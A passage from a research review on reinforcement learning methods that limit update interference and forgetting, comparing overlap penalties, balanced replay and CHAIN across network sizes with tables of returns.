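| Weak overlap penalty | 826 | 184 | 248 | 51 |
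| Strong overlap penalty | 783 | 103 | 266 | 33 |
| Balanced replay | 863 | 206 | 269 | 29 |
| Strongest exploration bonus | 798 | 217 | 228 | 19 |

A weak penalty helped in three of the four cases, while a penalty ten times stronger cut TD-MPC2's return on the hopper by 42%. This again suggests that overlap can help through transfer as well as cause harm. For TD-MPC2, balanced replay did better than the weak penalty on both tasks, and on the hopper a stronger incentive to explore outperformed both. An intervention not aimed at interference can therefore work just as well, and Shi and colleagues say that the gains on these tasks do not isolate overlap as the cause.

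### Larger networks and newer agents

Tang and Berseth provide the best evidence on whether the gains persist in larger networks. They enlarged PPO's networks, which normally have two layers of 256 units, lowered the learning rate as the networks grew, and trained for ten million steps. Each cell shows the final return without and with CHAIN, over six runs.

| Network | Ant | Humanoid | Walker2d |
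|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times wider | 3,014 / 4,917 | 2,998 / 4,831 | 3,795 / 4,668 |
| 4 times deeper | 2,778 / 3,760 | 3,489 / 4,091 | 2,846 / 3,243 |
| 8 times deeper | 3,364 / 4,279 | 2,781 / 4,434 | 3,058 / 3,324 |

With networks eight times wider, CHAIN raised the return on Humanoid from 3,198 to 5,246. Each comparison used networks of the same size, so extra capacity cannot explain the difference. In shorter runs, CHAIN helped at almost every size with both the usual and the reduced learning rate, so a badly chosen step size is less likely to be the cause. However, the widest layers in the table have only 1,024 units. In language models, which are far larger, replaying past successes reduced forgetting, but by bringing back old data rather than by limiting the side effects of updates.

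For newer agents, the evidence is mainly the modest gains with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. These agents differ from DQN in many ways, and a method that raises an average score by 9% may be correcting a minor weakness rather than the main obstacle to learning.

The methods are also hard to compare. According to *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers still have no standard measure of how far performance falls back during training on a single task, especially for policy-gradient methods. Zhang and colleagues report the highest return an agent reached, Tang and Berseth mostly report its average return over several runs, and only Liu and colleagues measure drops below an earlier best. A method could raise the first two figures by speeding up learning without preventing any collapses.

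The learning-rate search for elephant units, the random contexts for IQ and the TD3 runs for CHAIN each rule out one alternative explanation, but no single experiment rules them all out. A stricter test would compare two agents whose updates change the estimates inside the batch by the same amount but the estimates outside it by different amounts, and count how often each agent's performance falls below its earlier best. Running both agents on shifting and on shuffled data would show how much of the harm depends on the shift.
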